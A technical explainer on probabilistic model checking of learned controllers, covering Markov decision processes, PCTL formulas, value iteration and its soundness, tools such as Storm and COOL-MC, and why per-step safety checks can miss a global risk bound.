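# Probabilistic model checking of learned controllers, and the gap between local and global safety guarantees

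## Controllers, Markov models and probabilistic specifications

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a system is to behave in a specified way. An engineer supplies a mathematical model of the system, in which chance decides some of the steps, and a requirement written in a formal language, for instance that a robot should enter an unsafe area with probability at most 20%. A program called a model checker then solves equations over the states of the model. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), the answer is either a yes or no or the probability itself, up to some guaranteed precision. The calculation covers all possible runs of the model, whereas simulation samples only some of them. The result holds for the real system only as far as the model fits it.

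The field began in the 1980s with the verification of randomised algorithms. In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) trace the earliest methods to the difficulty of proving these algorithms correct, especially when several processes run at once. Engineers later applied the technique to network protocols, airbags, pacemakers and spacecraft. In robotics, Kwiatkowska and her co-authors see a shift from verifying finished designs towards constructing controllers that meet a specification, and a growing exchange with machine learning, which often uses the same kind of model.

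A controller is the part of a system that picks its actions. A learned controller picks them using a rule that an algorithm derived from trial and error or from examples. Nobody can tell from the rule itself how often the controller will fail, but a model checker can calculate this. The calculation matters because a controller may pass a safety check at every step and still fail over a whole run more often than its designers permit.

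### Decision processes, policies and chains

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states, one of them initial, and a finite set of actions. For every state $s$ and every action $a$ available there, the model fixes the probability $P(s,a,s')$ of each next state $s'$, and these probabilities add up to 1. At each step of a run, the controller picks an action, and the next state is then drawn at random according to these probabilities. They depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that affects what can happen next, such as fuel used or doors already locked. Labels mark the states that a requirement refers to, such as "goal" states or "bad" states, which the system should avoid.

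*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies shields, which are components that block or replace a controller's actions at run time. It uses an MDP small enough to calculate by hand. A run passes through $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ in that order unless it fails on the way.

- In $s_0$ the controller has two actions. The risky one leads to a bad state with probability 0.1 and to $s_1$ with probability 0.9. The cautious one leads to $s_1$ for certain.
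- In $s_1$ it has the same two actions, with $s_2$ as the next stop.
- In $s_2$ it has no influence. The run ends in the bad state with probability 0.1 and ends safely with probability 0.9.

One can picture a vehicle with two optional short cuts and, at the end, a dangerous crossing that it cannot avoid.

A policy is the rule by which the controller picks actions. In *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues define it generally as a function that maps the whole run so far to a probability for each action available in the current state. They call it an adversary, a name from settings where an unknown environment makes the choices. Other common names are "strategy" and "scheduler". A policy is memoryless if it depends only on the current state, and deterministic if it never randomises.

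Fixing the policy removes every open choice and leaves a purely random system, the induced Markov chain. If a memoryless policy $\pi$ picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(s)(a)$, the chain moves from $s$ to $s'$ with probability

$$P^{\pi}(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(s)(a)\cdot P(s,a,s').$$

Suppose the vehicle tosses a fair coin in $s_0$ and again in $s_1$ to choose between the risky and the cautious action. In the induced chain, it fails with probability 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.05 in each of those states and moves on with probability 0.95.

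The chain is larger when the policy has memory. For example, a policy might toss the coin in $s_0$ and afterwards take the risky action in $s_1$ only if it was cautious before. Its behaviour in $s_1$ depends on how it got there, so the chain needs two copies of $s_1$, one for each past. In the general construction, every finite run is a state, so the chain is infinite. Forejt and colleagues show that a finite chain is enough whenever the policy needs only finite memory.

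### Where the policy comes from

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each. It searches for a policy that maximises the expected sum

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{N}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward at step $t$, $N$ is the length of a trial, and the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, gives later rewards less weight. For large problems the policy is usually a neural network that takes a description of the state and returns an action. Nothing in this objective places a ceiling on the probability of a bad state. A penalty for failure lowers the sum, but a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it.

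In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a neural network to schedule maintenance for three bridges that share one repair budget. In each period, the network chooses one of four actions for each bridge (doing nothing, minor maintenance, major maintenance or replacement), which gives 64 joint actions. Because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of bridges, Gross's tool builds the policy's induced chain by starting from the initial state and adding only the states that the policy can reach. The model checker computed a 3.5% probability of a safety violation over 20 years on this chain, compared with 0% for the best possible policy. The 3.5% shows how far the network fell short of the best policy in this model. It is not an estimate for real bridges, because Gross made up the deterioration rates.

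In apprenticeship learning, the learner sees expert demonstrations but no reward. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) uses the standard formulation, in which the unknown reward of a state is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s)=\omega^{T} f(s)$, and the weight vector $\omega$ has length at most 1. Each policy has a vector of expected features, which gives the average discounted total of each feature over the policy's runs. The algorithm finds the weights that maximize the expert's advantage over the best policy found so far, computes the optimal policy for those weights, and adds it to the set of policies. It stops when the expert's advantage falls below a chosen error bound, at which point the learner has matched the expert only on the chosen features.

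A policy learned from demonstrations can be much less safe than the expert's. In an example by Zhou and Li, an agent crosses a grid of 8 by 8 cells, some of them unsafe, from the upper left corner to the lower right. At each step, the agent has a 20% chance of moving at random instead of as intended. The expert's policy enters an unsafe cell within 64 steps with probability 24.6%, while the policy that the algorithm learned from 10,000 demonstrations does so with probability 82.6%. Every demonstration had reached the goal without entering an unsafe cell. With a failure rate of 24.6%, this cannot happen by luck in 10,000 runs, so the sample must have excluded the expert's failures. The reconstructed reward map gave high values to the goal but hardly distinguished unsafe cells from their neighbours.

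### Writing the requirement down

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a formal language for requirements of this kind. It has state formulas $\phi$, which are true or false of a state, and path formulas $\psi$, which are true or false of a run. The part of it that matters here has the following grammar:

$$\phi ::= \text{true} \mid l \mid \neg\phi \mid \phi\wedge\phi \mid P_{\bowtie p}[\psi]$$

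$$\psi ::= X\,\phi \mid \phi_1\, U\, \phi_2 \mid \phi_1\, U^{\le k}\, \phi_2$$

Here $l$ is a label, $\bowtie$ is one of $\le$, $<$, $\ge$ and $>$, and $p$ is a probability. The path formula $X\,\phi$ ("next") is true of a run if $\phi$ holds in its second state. The formula $\phi_1\,U\,\phi_2$ ("until") is true if $\phi_2$ holds in some state of the run and $\phi_1$ holds in every state before that one. The bounded version, $U^{\le k}$, also requires $\phi_2$ to hold within $k$ steps. The probability operator turns a path formula into a state formula. $P_{\bowtie p}[\psi]$ is true in a state if the probability that a run from that state satisfies $\psi$ meets the bound $\bowtie p$.

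The requirement for the grid is

$$P_{\le 0.2}\,[\,\text{true}\; U^{\le 64}\; \textit{unsafe}\,].$$

Since "true" holds in every state, the left side of the until imposes no condition, and the formula requires the probability of reaching the unsafe area within 64 steps to be at most 20%. The expert's induced chain violates this requirement with a probability of 24.6%, and the learned policy's chain violates it by far more. "True until $\phi$" is abbreviated as $F\,\phi$ ("eventually"), while $G\,\phi$ ("always") requires $\phi$ in every state of the run. Requiring $F\,\textit{bad}$ to have probability at most 0.2 is therefore the same as requiring $G\,\neg\textit{bad}$ to have probability at least 0.8.

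A formula with the $P$ operator is a state formula, so it can be nested inside another. For example, $P_{\le 0.2}[F\; P_{\ge 0.5}[X\,\textit{unsafe}]]$ limits to 0.2 the probability of ever reaching a state where the next step has at least a 0.5 probability of being unsafe. Most safety requirements for controllers don't use nesting. Heck and colleagues use the unnested form $P_{\le\nu}[F\,\textit{bad}]$, where the safety threshold $\nu$ is the largest permitted probability of ever reaching a bad state.

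The same formula has different meanings on a chain and on an MDP. On an induced chain, it tests one controller. On an MDP, the bound must hold for all possible policies, according to *The P operator*, a manual page for the widely used model checker PRISM. An upper bound therefore holds on an MDP only if the most dangerous policy satisfies it. An MDP that fails this test may still admit many safe controllers. For that reason, PRISM also accepts the queries $P_{\min=?}$ and $P_{\max=?}$, which return the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy attains, and it can produce a policy that attains them.

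### Computing the probabilities

For a Markov chain the calculation is a system of linear equations. Let $x_s$ be the probability of ever reaching a bad state from $s$. Then $x_s=1$ if $s$ is bad, $x_s=0$ if no path leads from $s$ to a bad state, and otherwise

$$x_s=\sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,x_{s'}.$$

For the vehicle that tosses a coin twice, the equations can be solved backwards, giving $x_{s_2}=0.1$, then $x_{s_1}=0.05+0.95\cdot 0.1=0.145$, and $x_{s_0}=0.05+0.95\cdot 0.145=0.18775$. With a step bound of $k$, an even simpler procedure starts from the values for zero steps (1 for bad states, 0 for all others) and applies the sum $k$ times, keeping the bad states at 1 throughout. Checking the grid formula therefore takes 64 rounds.

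Computing the probability of an outcome requires solving equations because a model can contain loops. Forejt and colleagues describe a system that can choose between two procedures for completing a task. The careful one succeeds with probability 0.3, fails permanently with probability 0.1, and otherwise returns the system to the start. The quick one succeeds or fails with probability 0.5 each. If a controller always uses the careful procedure, its probability $x$ of eventually failing satisfies $x=0.6x+0.1$, so $x=0.25$. This is higher than the 0.1 for a single attempt because the controller may attempt the procedure many times.

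In an MDP the controller's choice enters as a minimum or a maximum over actions. These are the Bellman equations:

$$x_s=\min_a\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,x_{s'}\qquad\text{or}\qquad x_s=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,x_{s'},$$

with the same fixed values as before for bad states and for states where the probability in question is 0. For the task, the minimum gives $x=\min(0.6x+0.1,\;0.5)$, with the solution 0.25, and the maximum gives 0.5. It may seem surprising that one equation per state is enough, when policies may randomise and remember everything. But what can happen after $s$ does not depend on how the run came to $s$, so an action that is best there once is best there always. Randomising yields an average of the actions' values, and an average is never lower than the smallest of them or higher than the largest. Some memoryless deterministic policy therefore attains each extreme.

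The equations can have solutions that are not the true probabilities. If the controller in the task can also choose to "wait" at the start, an action that changes nothing, the equation for the maximum becomes $x=\max(x,\,0.5)$. Every number from 0.5 to 1 solves it, but the true probability is the least solution, 0.5. For the minimum, the controller can avoid failure by waiting forever, so the true probability is 0. The algorithm must find such states by searching the model's graph before it computes the other probabilities. After this search, the solution for the minimum is unique.

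Linear programming can solve the equations exactly but does not scale to large models. Most tools offer value iteration, which starts from 0 and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. After $n$ rounds it gives the probability of reaching the target within $n$ steps, which rises towards the true value as $n$ grows. The usual rule is to stop when the values hardly change, but this does not bound the error. Forejt and colleagues use value iteration on a task where the highest probability of success is 0.75. They stop when no value changes by more than 0.001 and get 0.74849, which is off by more than that tolerance. If the target is a bad state, an approximation from below understates the danger.

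*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) lists unsound algorithms of this sort among the ways a model checker can be wrong, along with ordinary bugs, rounding errors and faults in external solvers. It proposes that the tool provide a certificate with its answer. For an upper bound, the certificate is a list of numbers, one per state, none of which increases when the Bellman operator is applied once. Any such list lies on or above the true probabilities. To confirm that the minimal failure probability of the task is at most 0.26, one computes 0.6 · 0.26 + 0.1 = 0.256, which is no larger than 0.26. The value 0.24 fails the test because the same calculation raises it to 0.244. Checking a certificate is so much easier than solving the model that the team could prove a checker correct with a proof assistant. They used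 this checker to certify the reference results of a standard benchmark collection.

### Minimal risk, maximal risk and action risk

Three quantities describe how dangerous a position is. The minimal risk $V_{\min}(s)$ is the probability of reaching a bad state from $s$ under the safest policy, and $V_{\max}(s)$ is the same under the most dangerous one. They are the solutions of the two Bellman equations above. The action risk

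$$Q_{\min}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,V_{\min}(s')$$

is the probability of reaching a bad state if the controller takes $a$ in $s$ and follows the safest policy from then on. Outside the bad states, $V_{\min}(s)$ is the smallest of the action risks in $s$.

We compute the vehicle's values backwards from $s_2$, where the controller has no influence and so $V_{\min}(s_2)=V_{\max}(s_2)=0.1$. In $s_1$ the cautious action has an action risk of 0.1, all from the crossing ahead, and the risky action has 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19. Hence $V_{\min}(s_1)=0.1$ and $V_{\max}(s_1)=0.19$. In $s_0$ the action risks are again 0.1 and 0.19, because $Q_{\min}$ is computed with the cautious action in $s_1$. The most dangerous policy takes the risky action in both states, so $V_{\max}(s_0)=0.1+0.9\cdot 0.19=0.271$. For $(s_0,s_1,s_2)$, this gives $V_{\min}=(0.1,\,0.1,\,0.1)$ and $V_{\max}=(0.271,\,0.19,\,0.1)$, the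 values that Heck and colleagues report.

The MDP has only four memoryless deterministic policies:

| Action in $s_0$ | Action in $s_1$ | Probability of reaching a bad state |
|---|---|---|
| cautious | cautious | 0.1 |
| risky | cautious | 0.19 |
| cautious | risky | 0.19 |
| risky | risky | 0.271 |

A safe controller exists exactly when $V_{\min}(s_0)\le\nu$, and every controller is safe exactly when $V_{\max}(s_0)\le\nu$. A threshold of $\nu=0.2$ lies between these two values, so safety depends on the policy. The first three policies in the table meet the threshold. The last exceeds it because it takes both risky actions, although taking either one alone would be safe. The policy that chooses between the two actions with equal probability in both states also meets the threshold, with a value of 0.18775, even though it takes both risky actions in 22.5% of its runs. The threshold applies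 to all of a policy's runs together, so no single run can show whether the policy meets it.

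## What a learner can ask a probabilistic model checker

A learning algorithm that has a model of its environment can consult a model checker while it searches for a policy. Each question it puts is an oracle query, and the answer steers the next learning step. Four kinds of query matter here:

- With a verdict query, the learner asks whether a given policy meets a formula such as $P_{\le\nu}[F\,\textit{bad}]$. The checker returns yes or no.
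- With a probability query, it asks how likely the policy is to reach a bad state. The checker returns a number.
- With a value query, it asks for $V_{\min}(s)$ and $Q_{\min}(s,a)$ everywhere. The checker returns a table, which describes the MDP and not any one policy.
- With a counterexample query, it asks why a policy fails. The checker returns a set of violating runs, or a part of the model, whose total probability exceeds the threshold.

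Suppose that the vehicle from the earlier example, with two optional short cuts and a dangerous crossing, takes both short cuts, and that $\nu=0.2$. The verdict is no, and the probability of reaching the bad state is 0.271. The table gives an action risk of 0.19 for each short cut and 0.1 for each cautious action. The counterexample consists of the three runs that end in the bad state, with probabilities 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081. It needs all three because any two add up to at most 0.19, which is below $\nu$.

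A number is more useful to a learner than a yes-or-no verdict because it determines the verdict for every threshold and shows whether a change has helped. For example, a policy that improves from 0.271 to 0.21 still fails at $\nu=0.2$, so the verdict alone would not show the improvement. Neither the number nor the verdict shows where to change the policy. For that, the learner needs the table, which compares the actions in each state, or the counterexample, which shows the runs on which the policy goes wrong.

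A learner can also use the table to check someone else's claims about a state. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) asked three language models questions about seven small environments, such as which action is best in a state or which of two states is safer. They graded the answers against exact values from a model checker. A reasoning model passed 85% of the tests and a mid-size model passed 70%, while a model with one billion parameters did worse than random guessing.

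### Proposing and checking

In oracle-guided synthesis, a learner proposes a policy, a verifier checks it, and the learner uses the result to propose a better one. The loop ends when the verifier accepts a policy. Any guarantee comes from the verifier alone, so the learner can be unreliable. It may be a neural network, a language model or a sampling-based planner.

The loop is not guaranteed to end. If $V_{\min}(s_0)>\nu$, no policy is safe and the learner can search forever. One value query at the start would reveal this if the checker can solve the whole MDP.

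If it can, the checker can also output the safest policy, but there are still good reasons to learn a policy in some cases. The safest policy may be useless for the actual task, for example because it never lets a vehicle set off. The MDP may be too large to solve even when the chain induced by a single policy is not. And if the controller cannot observe the full state, finding a safe policy is much harder than checking one.

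### Checking a neural network with COOL-MC

COOL-MC, the tool that Gross used for the network of three bridges, connects trained policies to the model checker Storm. It builds the induced chain as follows:

1. Start in the initial state.
2. Feed the description of the state to the neural network and read off the chosen action.
3. Look this action up in the MDP and add every state to which it can lead, with its probability.
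4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each new state, but do not go beyond states where the formula is already decided, such as bad states.
5. When no new states turn up, pass the chain and the formula to Storm.

The procedure uses only the network's choices, so the network's internal structure does not affect the result. The policy must be memoryless and deterministic, and the states and actions must be discrete. If the network picks an action that is unavailable in a state, COOL-MC substitutes the first available one in alphabetical order. The computed probability therefore holds for the network together with this rule, which a deployed controller would also have to follow.

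In a case study from 2026, Gross applied the tool to a blood bank that orders platelets, a blood component that expires within about five days. The state records the day of the week, the stock at each of five ages, the pending order and the phase of the day. On weekdays the policy orders between 0 and 30 units, as far as storage allows, and random demand then reduces the stock. Training penalised a missing unit five times as heavily as an expired one. The requirement was

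$$P_{\le 0.05}\,[\,F^{\le 200}\;\textit{empty}\,],$$

where 200 steps correspond to 100 days. The MDP has 1,684,220 states, but the chain of the trained network has only 5,209. Storm computed a probability of 2.9% that the stock runs out, so the network meets the requirement.

The MDP was still small enough for Storm to solve as a whole. Under the best policy for this property, the stock runs out with a probability of about $3\cdot 10^{-10}$, far lower than under the network, although the network also had to balance shortages against waste. At this size, model checking showed how far the learned policy fell short and could have supplied a much safer one. Gross argues for checking only the chain because this remains possible for larger models.

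Further queries on the same network show how the failures happen. Gross used the until operator to ask how likely the stock is to run out without first dropping below five units. The probability was 1.5%, about half of the total probability of running out. In these cases a sudden peak in demand empties the store, so a low-stock warning would come too late.

Probability queries can also serve as experiments on a policy. In the bridge study, Gross altered the network's input so that it always indicated the last four years of the 20-year trial. The probability that a bridge fails rose from 3.5% to 7.5%. This suggests that the network does too little maintenance towards the end of a trial, since training does not penalize failures after the trial ends.

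### Policies written by language models

A policy network usually gets its weights from training. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had language models write them directly as numbers. This is feasible for small networks because simple rules translate into weights. For example, two neurons are enough to test whether an integer feature $f$ has reached a value $c$:

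$$\max(0,\,f-c+1)-\max(0,\,f-c)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f\ge c\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The language model received the MDP as program code, the formula, a short description and the shape of the network. It had to write the network's weights and list some states with the actions the network should choose there, and a program tested whether the network chose them. The language model could then correct the network using a table of optimal actions that Storm had computed. Finally, COOL-MC checked the policy. If the policy failed the check, the language model received the computed probability, a sample of the network's decisions and one simulated run, and then edited the weights. This feedback did not include a counterexample, so the language model had to infer which decisions caused the failure.

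Gross compared each policy with $P_{\max}$, the best probability that any policy can attain. Two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, each made three attempts at three tasks:

| Task | Formula | Best attainable probability |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing a slippery grid with holes | $F\,\textit{goal}$ | 0.822 |
| Driving a taxi that must refuel between jobs | $F\,(\textit{jobs done}=2)$ | 1 |
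| Trading on a simplified stock market | $F\,\textit{success}$ | 1 |

All 18 policies came within 0.0001 of the optimum before the language model had received any optimal actions or results from the model checker.

A further test required the taxi to finish both jobs without carrying a passenger on fewer than four units of fuel. All six attempts eventually succeeded. In one, the first network met the requirement with probability 1 although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. Correcting it with the table raised this share to 98.4% but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. One round of feedback from the model checker restored the probability to 1. The share of optimal actions is a poor guide to safety because it counts states that the policy never reaches and gives no extra weight to states that every run must pass through.

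The formula also limits what a check can reveal. All six taxi networks from the first test completed two jobs perfectly, but when Gross gave them a third, four completed it with probability 1 and two with probability 0. The failures occurred in states that arise only after the second job, where the original formula no longer applied.

These results are better evidence for the value of checking than for the value of feedback. The model checker's feedback repaired a network in only one of 24 attempts. The largest model had 16,496 states, and the publicly available tasks may have been in the language models' training data.

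### Controllers that cannot see the state

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the controller receives an observation that several states may share. A robot might see the colour of the floor but not its own position. The controller must then use its memory of past observations, and no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether a sufficiently safe policy exists. Checking a single policy with finite memory is comparatively easy, because combining it with the POMDP gives an ordinary finite Markov chain. Such a policy is called a finite-state controller. It consists of a set of nodes and a rule that picks the action and the next node from the current node and observation.

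Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, exploit this difference. Their method, CPLUS, adapts L*, an algorithm by Dana Angluin that learns a finite automaton by asking questions. CPLUS divides the questions between two oracles:

- In an action query, it asks what to do after a particular history of observations and actions. DESPOT, a planner that samples possible futures, answers this.
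- In a model-checking query, it asks whether a complete controller is safe enough. Storm answers yes or returns a counterexample.

The method records the actions the planner recommends in a table with one row per history and one column per possible continuation. Histories with identical rows become a single node of the controller. If Storm finds that the controller violates the specification, CPLUS searches the violating runs for a point where the planner would have chosen a different action. Such a difference means that the table has merged histories that need different treatment, and the method adds a column to separate them.

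In the team's example, a robot starts at the left edge of a grid four cells wide. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. The probability that the robot leaves the grid or enters a bad cell must be below 0.3. The first controller always moves right. Storm returns a single violating run, in which four successful moves to the right take the robot off the grid. This run has probability $0.9^4\approx 0.656$. The corrected controller moves right three times and then alternates between two safe cells. It succeeds with probability at least $0.9^3=0.729$, so Storm accepts it.

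Any controller that CPLUS returns is safe in the model, even if the planner's suggestions were bad. This matters because the planner, DESPOT, does not optimise safety exactly. It discounts the future by a factor of 0.95 per step, so a failure 50 steps ahead has only 8% of the weight of an immediate one. If the planner would choose the same actions as a rejected controller along all the violating runs, its policy is unsafe too, since those runs alone exceed the permitted probability. CPLUS then stops without returning a controller. It is guaranteed to find one only if the planner's policy is safe by some margin and needs only finite memory.

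Chakraborty and colleagues compared CPLUS with PAYNT, a tool that searches through controllers of growing size, and with Storm's built-in method for POMDPs. On random grids with a permitted failure probability of 0.5, CPLUS solved all five instances of size 5 by 5 but none of size 20 by 20. PAYNT solved four of the five largest in about a hundredth of a second, because a controller with one node was enough, and Storm found no useful policy on any grid. In a corridor where the robot has to go right 50 times and then down, CPLUS learned a controller with 53 nodes in 139 seconds, PAYNT found none within 600 seconds, and Storm needed one second. Given these mixed results, the team recommends CPLUS as one method among several.

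### Numerical answers that err on the unsafe side

When a learner's safety guarantee rests only on verification, a wrong result from the checker invalidates the guarantee. Ordinary value iteration approaches the true probability from below, which is cautious when estimating the chance of reaching a goal but understates the risk of reaching a bad state.

The error can be thousands of times larger than the user's tolerance. Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, ran PRISM and Storm on a small MDP where the true value is 0.75. With a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, both returned 0.7248. If the target had been a bad state and the threshold 0.73, both would have accepted an unsafe system. The error arises because runs can move slowly through the model, so each round of value iteration changes the value very little. For example, if a run in some state fails with probability $10^{-7}$ per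 step, ends safely with the same probability, and otherwise stays, it eventually fails with probability 0.5. But the first round changes the value from 0 to only $10^{-7}$, and the algorithm stops there because the change is below the tolerance.

Formulas with a step bound, such as the platelet requirement, do not have this problem. For any other formula, a safety claim needs a proven upper bound, which several methods can provide.

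Interval iteration runs the calculation twice, once from 0 and once from 1, until the two results are close enough. For the task whose careful procedure fails with probability 0.1 and returns to the start with probability 0.6, the equation is $x=0.6x+0.1$ and the true value is 0.25. Ten rounds bound it between 0.2485 and 0.2545. In an MDP, the calculation from 1 can get stuck. If the controller in the task can also wait forever, the upper value for the maximum stays at 1, which is one of the false solutions of its equation. The checker must therefore first merge each set of states in which the controller can remain forever. Interval iteration can also be slow. On the MDP with the true value 0.75, both tools needed about 300,000 rounds.

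Sound value iteration obtains its bounds from the calculation itself. For a Markov chain, let $r_k(s)$ be the probability of reaching a bad state from $s$ within $k$ steps, and $u_k(s)$ the probability that the outcome is still open after $k$ steps. Quatmann and Katoen prove that, once every $u_k(s)$ is below 1,

$$r_k(s_0)+u_k(s_0)\cdot\min_{s}\frac{r_k(s)}{1-u_k(s)}\;\le\; x_{s_0}\;\le\; r_k(s_0)+u_k(s_0)\cdot\max_{s}\frac{r_k(s)}{1-u_k(s)},$$

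where $s$ ranges over the states in which the outcome is open. The fraction is the sum of a geometric series. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) explains the upper bound as the extreme case in which the most dangerous state always leads back to itself after $k$ steps and so gets another try. In the task there is only one open state, with $r_1=0.1$ and $u_1=0.6$. Both bounds equal $0.1+0.6\cdot 0.1/0.4=0.25$, the exact answer, after a single round. On a large set of benchmarks the method was about 20% faster on average than interval iteration.

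*Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) presents an algorithm that guesses an upper bound and then tries to prove it. The algorithm runs ordinary value iteration until it stops, adds a small margin to every value, and applies the Bellman equations again. If no value rises, the guess is a valid upper bound, as with the certificates of Chatterjee and colleagues. If the attempt fails, value iteration continues with a smaller tolerance. Exact arithmetic with fractions is another option, but Hartmanns and Kaminski point out that its running time restricts it to smaller models.

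### Large models and simulation

All these methods store at least one number per state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features. In the platelet model, the eight features allow about 12.4 billion combinations. Limits on storage reduce these to the 1.7 million states of the MDP, and fixing one policy reduces those to 5,209. The reduction from fixing a policy depends on the policy and can be much smaller. In the bridge study, the chain for the failure query kept 27,856 of 156,579 states. Value queries cannot use this reduction because their table covers every action in every state, so they are the first to become infeasible as a model grows.

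Statistical model checking avoids storing the states. The program simulates many runs of the policy, counts the failures and reports an estimate with a confidence interval. According to D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, its memory use does not grow with the number of states, and it copes easily with models that have billions of them. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of runs. If $p$ is the true probability and $\hat p$ the share of failures in $n$ independent runs, then

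$$\Pr\big(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Keeping the right side at or below $\delta$ requires $n\ge\ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$. For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, which gives $3.689/0.0002$, or 18,445 runs. This number does not depend on the size of the model, but it rises quickly with precision, and an error of 0.001 takes a hundred times as many runs. Rare failures are therefore impractical to estimate this way. Under the best platelet policy, for example, the stock runs out about once in three billion simulated runs.

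A learner that queries repeatedly has to allow for error in every answer. If it tests 20 candidates at 95% confidence each and keeps the first that passes, the chance of accepting an unsafe one can be well above 5%. Dividing the permitted 5% error equally among the tests keeps that chance to at most 5%. Each test, now with $\delta=0.0025$, needs 33,424 runs, less than twice as many as before.

Simulation also requires runs that end, because without a step bound, a run that has not failed so far may still fail later. Each simulation also needs a fixed policy, so it can answer verdict and probability queries but cannot establish the minimal risk. D'Argenio and colleagues sample many policies at random and simulate each one. The best policy in the sample gives an upper bound on the minimal risk, up to statistical error. The sample may miss a better policy, so this kind of search cannot show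 that no safe policy exists.

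## How acceptable single steps add up to an unacceptable risk

A simple way to use the table of action risks that a value query returns is to permit an action only if

$$Q_{\min}(s,a)\le\nu.$$

This check is local because it tests one action in one state and ignores any risk the controller has already taken. But the designer wants a global bound, under which a run from the initial state reaches a bad state with probability at most $\nu$. A controller can pass the local check at every step of every run and still break the global bound.

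Consider the vehicle with two optional short cuts at $\nu=0.2$. Each short cut has an action risk of 0.19, so the check permits both, but the policy that takes both fails with probability 0.271, which exceeds $\nu$.

The value 0.19 for the first short cut is correct, but it belongs to a policy that takes the first short cut and skips the second. Of this 0.19, the dangerous crossing at the end accounts for 0.1, which no policy can avoid. The remaining 0.09 is the excess risk, $Q_{\min}(s,a)-V_{\min}(s)$, which the short cut adds to what was unavoidable. The second short cut has the same excess risk, but only 90% of runs get that far. The total is therefore

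$$0.1+0.09+0.9\cdot 0.09=0.271.$$

The local check compares 0.1 + 0.09 with the threshold in each of the two states but never adds the two excess risks. With ten short cuts in a row instead of two, each would still have an action risk of 0.19, because the safest continuation skips all the later ones. A vehicle that took all ten would fail with probability $1-0.9^{11}\approx 0.686$.

### The continuation that the controller does not follow

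The gap has three causes, which often occur together. One is that $Q_{\min}$ is calculated for an action followed by the safest policy, while the controller may do something else. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) note that their own shield, which compares each action with the safest one available, uses action values that hold only if all later choices are optimal for safety. They add that a series of bad choices can violate the requirement with high probability. Maximising reward can lead a learned controller to make such choices, since a short cut usually saves time.

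The same assumption applies when the check is a rule for whole runs. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines a run as correct under this kind of shield if each step meets a condition, and each condition relies on the agent behaving optimally afterwards. The condition on step 3 relies on optimal behaviour from step 4 onwards, but the condition on step 4 permits actions that are not optimal.

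One could instead check each action assuming the most dangerous continuation, but Jansen and colleagues warned that this may be too restrictive and may leave some states without any permitted action.

### A horizon that moves along with the controller

Many checks cover only the next few steps. Suppose that a machine has a 0.5% chance of failing permanently at each step, whatever its controller does, and that the check permits a 5% risk over the next ten steps. The risk over any ten steps is

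$$1-0.995^{10}\approx 4.9\%,$$

so the machine passes for as long as it works. Over 200 steps the risk is

$$1-0.995^{200}\approx 63.3\%.$$

The check covers a window of ten steps that moves forward with the machine, and the total risk passes 5% at step 11. A wrong assumption about the controller's later behaviour cannot be the cause, because the controller has no choices here. A running tally of the risk already taken would show that the total had passed 5%, but too late for the controller to do anything about it.

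A check with a short horizon can also miss a danger until it is unavoidable. On a one-way road that ends at a cliff, a ten-step check finds no risk until the cliff is ten steps away, and then it rejects every action. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) calls a state where the check rejects every action a stuck state, and shows that, for any fixed horizon, in some models the check permits actions that inevitably lead to one.

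Jansen and colleagues give three practical reasons for looking only a few steps ahead: over unlimited time the probability of a violation is often 1, errors in a learned model accumulate, and a longer horizon brings more states into the calculation. Their shield for the arcade game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze, looked ten steps ahead. In a small maze with one ghost, it raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts in a larger maze, the share rose only from 1% to 7%, and with four ghosts it stayed at 0%. Jansen and colleagues suggest that ten steps are too few to keep the player from being encircled. This is plausible, but they did not report results for a longer horizon, and the mazes differed in size as well as in the number of ghosts.

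A longer horizon does not close the gap by itself. Scarbro and colleagues consider a controller that starts in a safe state, takes only actions that pass the check, and never gets stuck. They prove that it reaches a bad state within $N$ steps with probability at most

$$1-(1-\nu)^N.$$

The bound does not depend on the length of the lookahead. For the actual run, the check establishes only that the next step leads to a bad state with probability at most $\nu$. Its results for later steps assume a continuation that the controller may not follow. For $\nu=0.05$ and 200 steps, the bound is 99.996%, which is useless as a guarantee.

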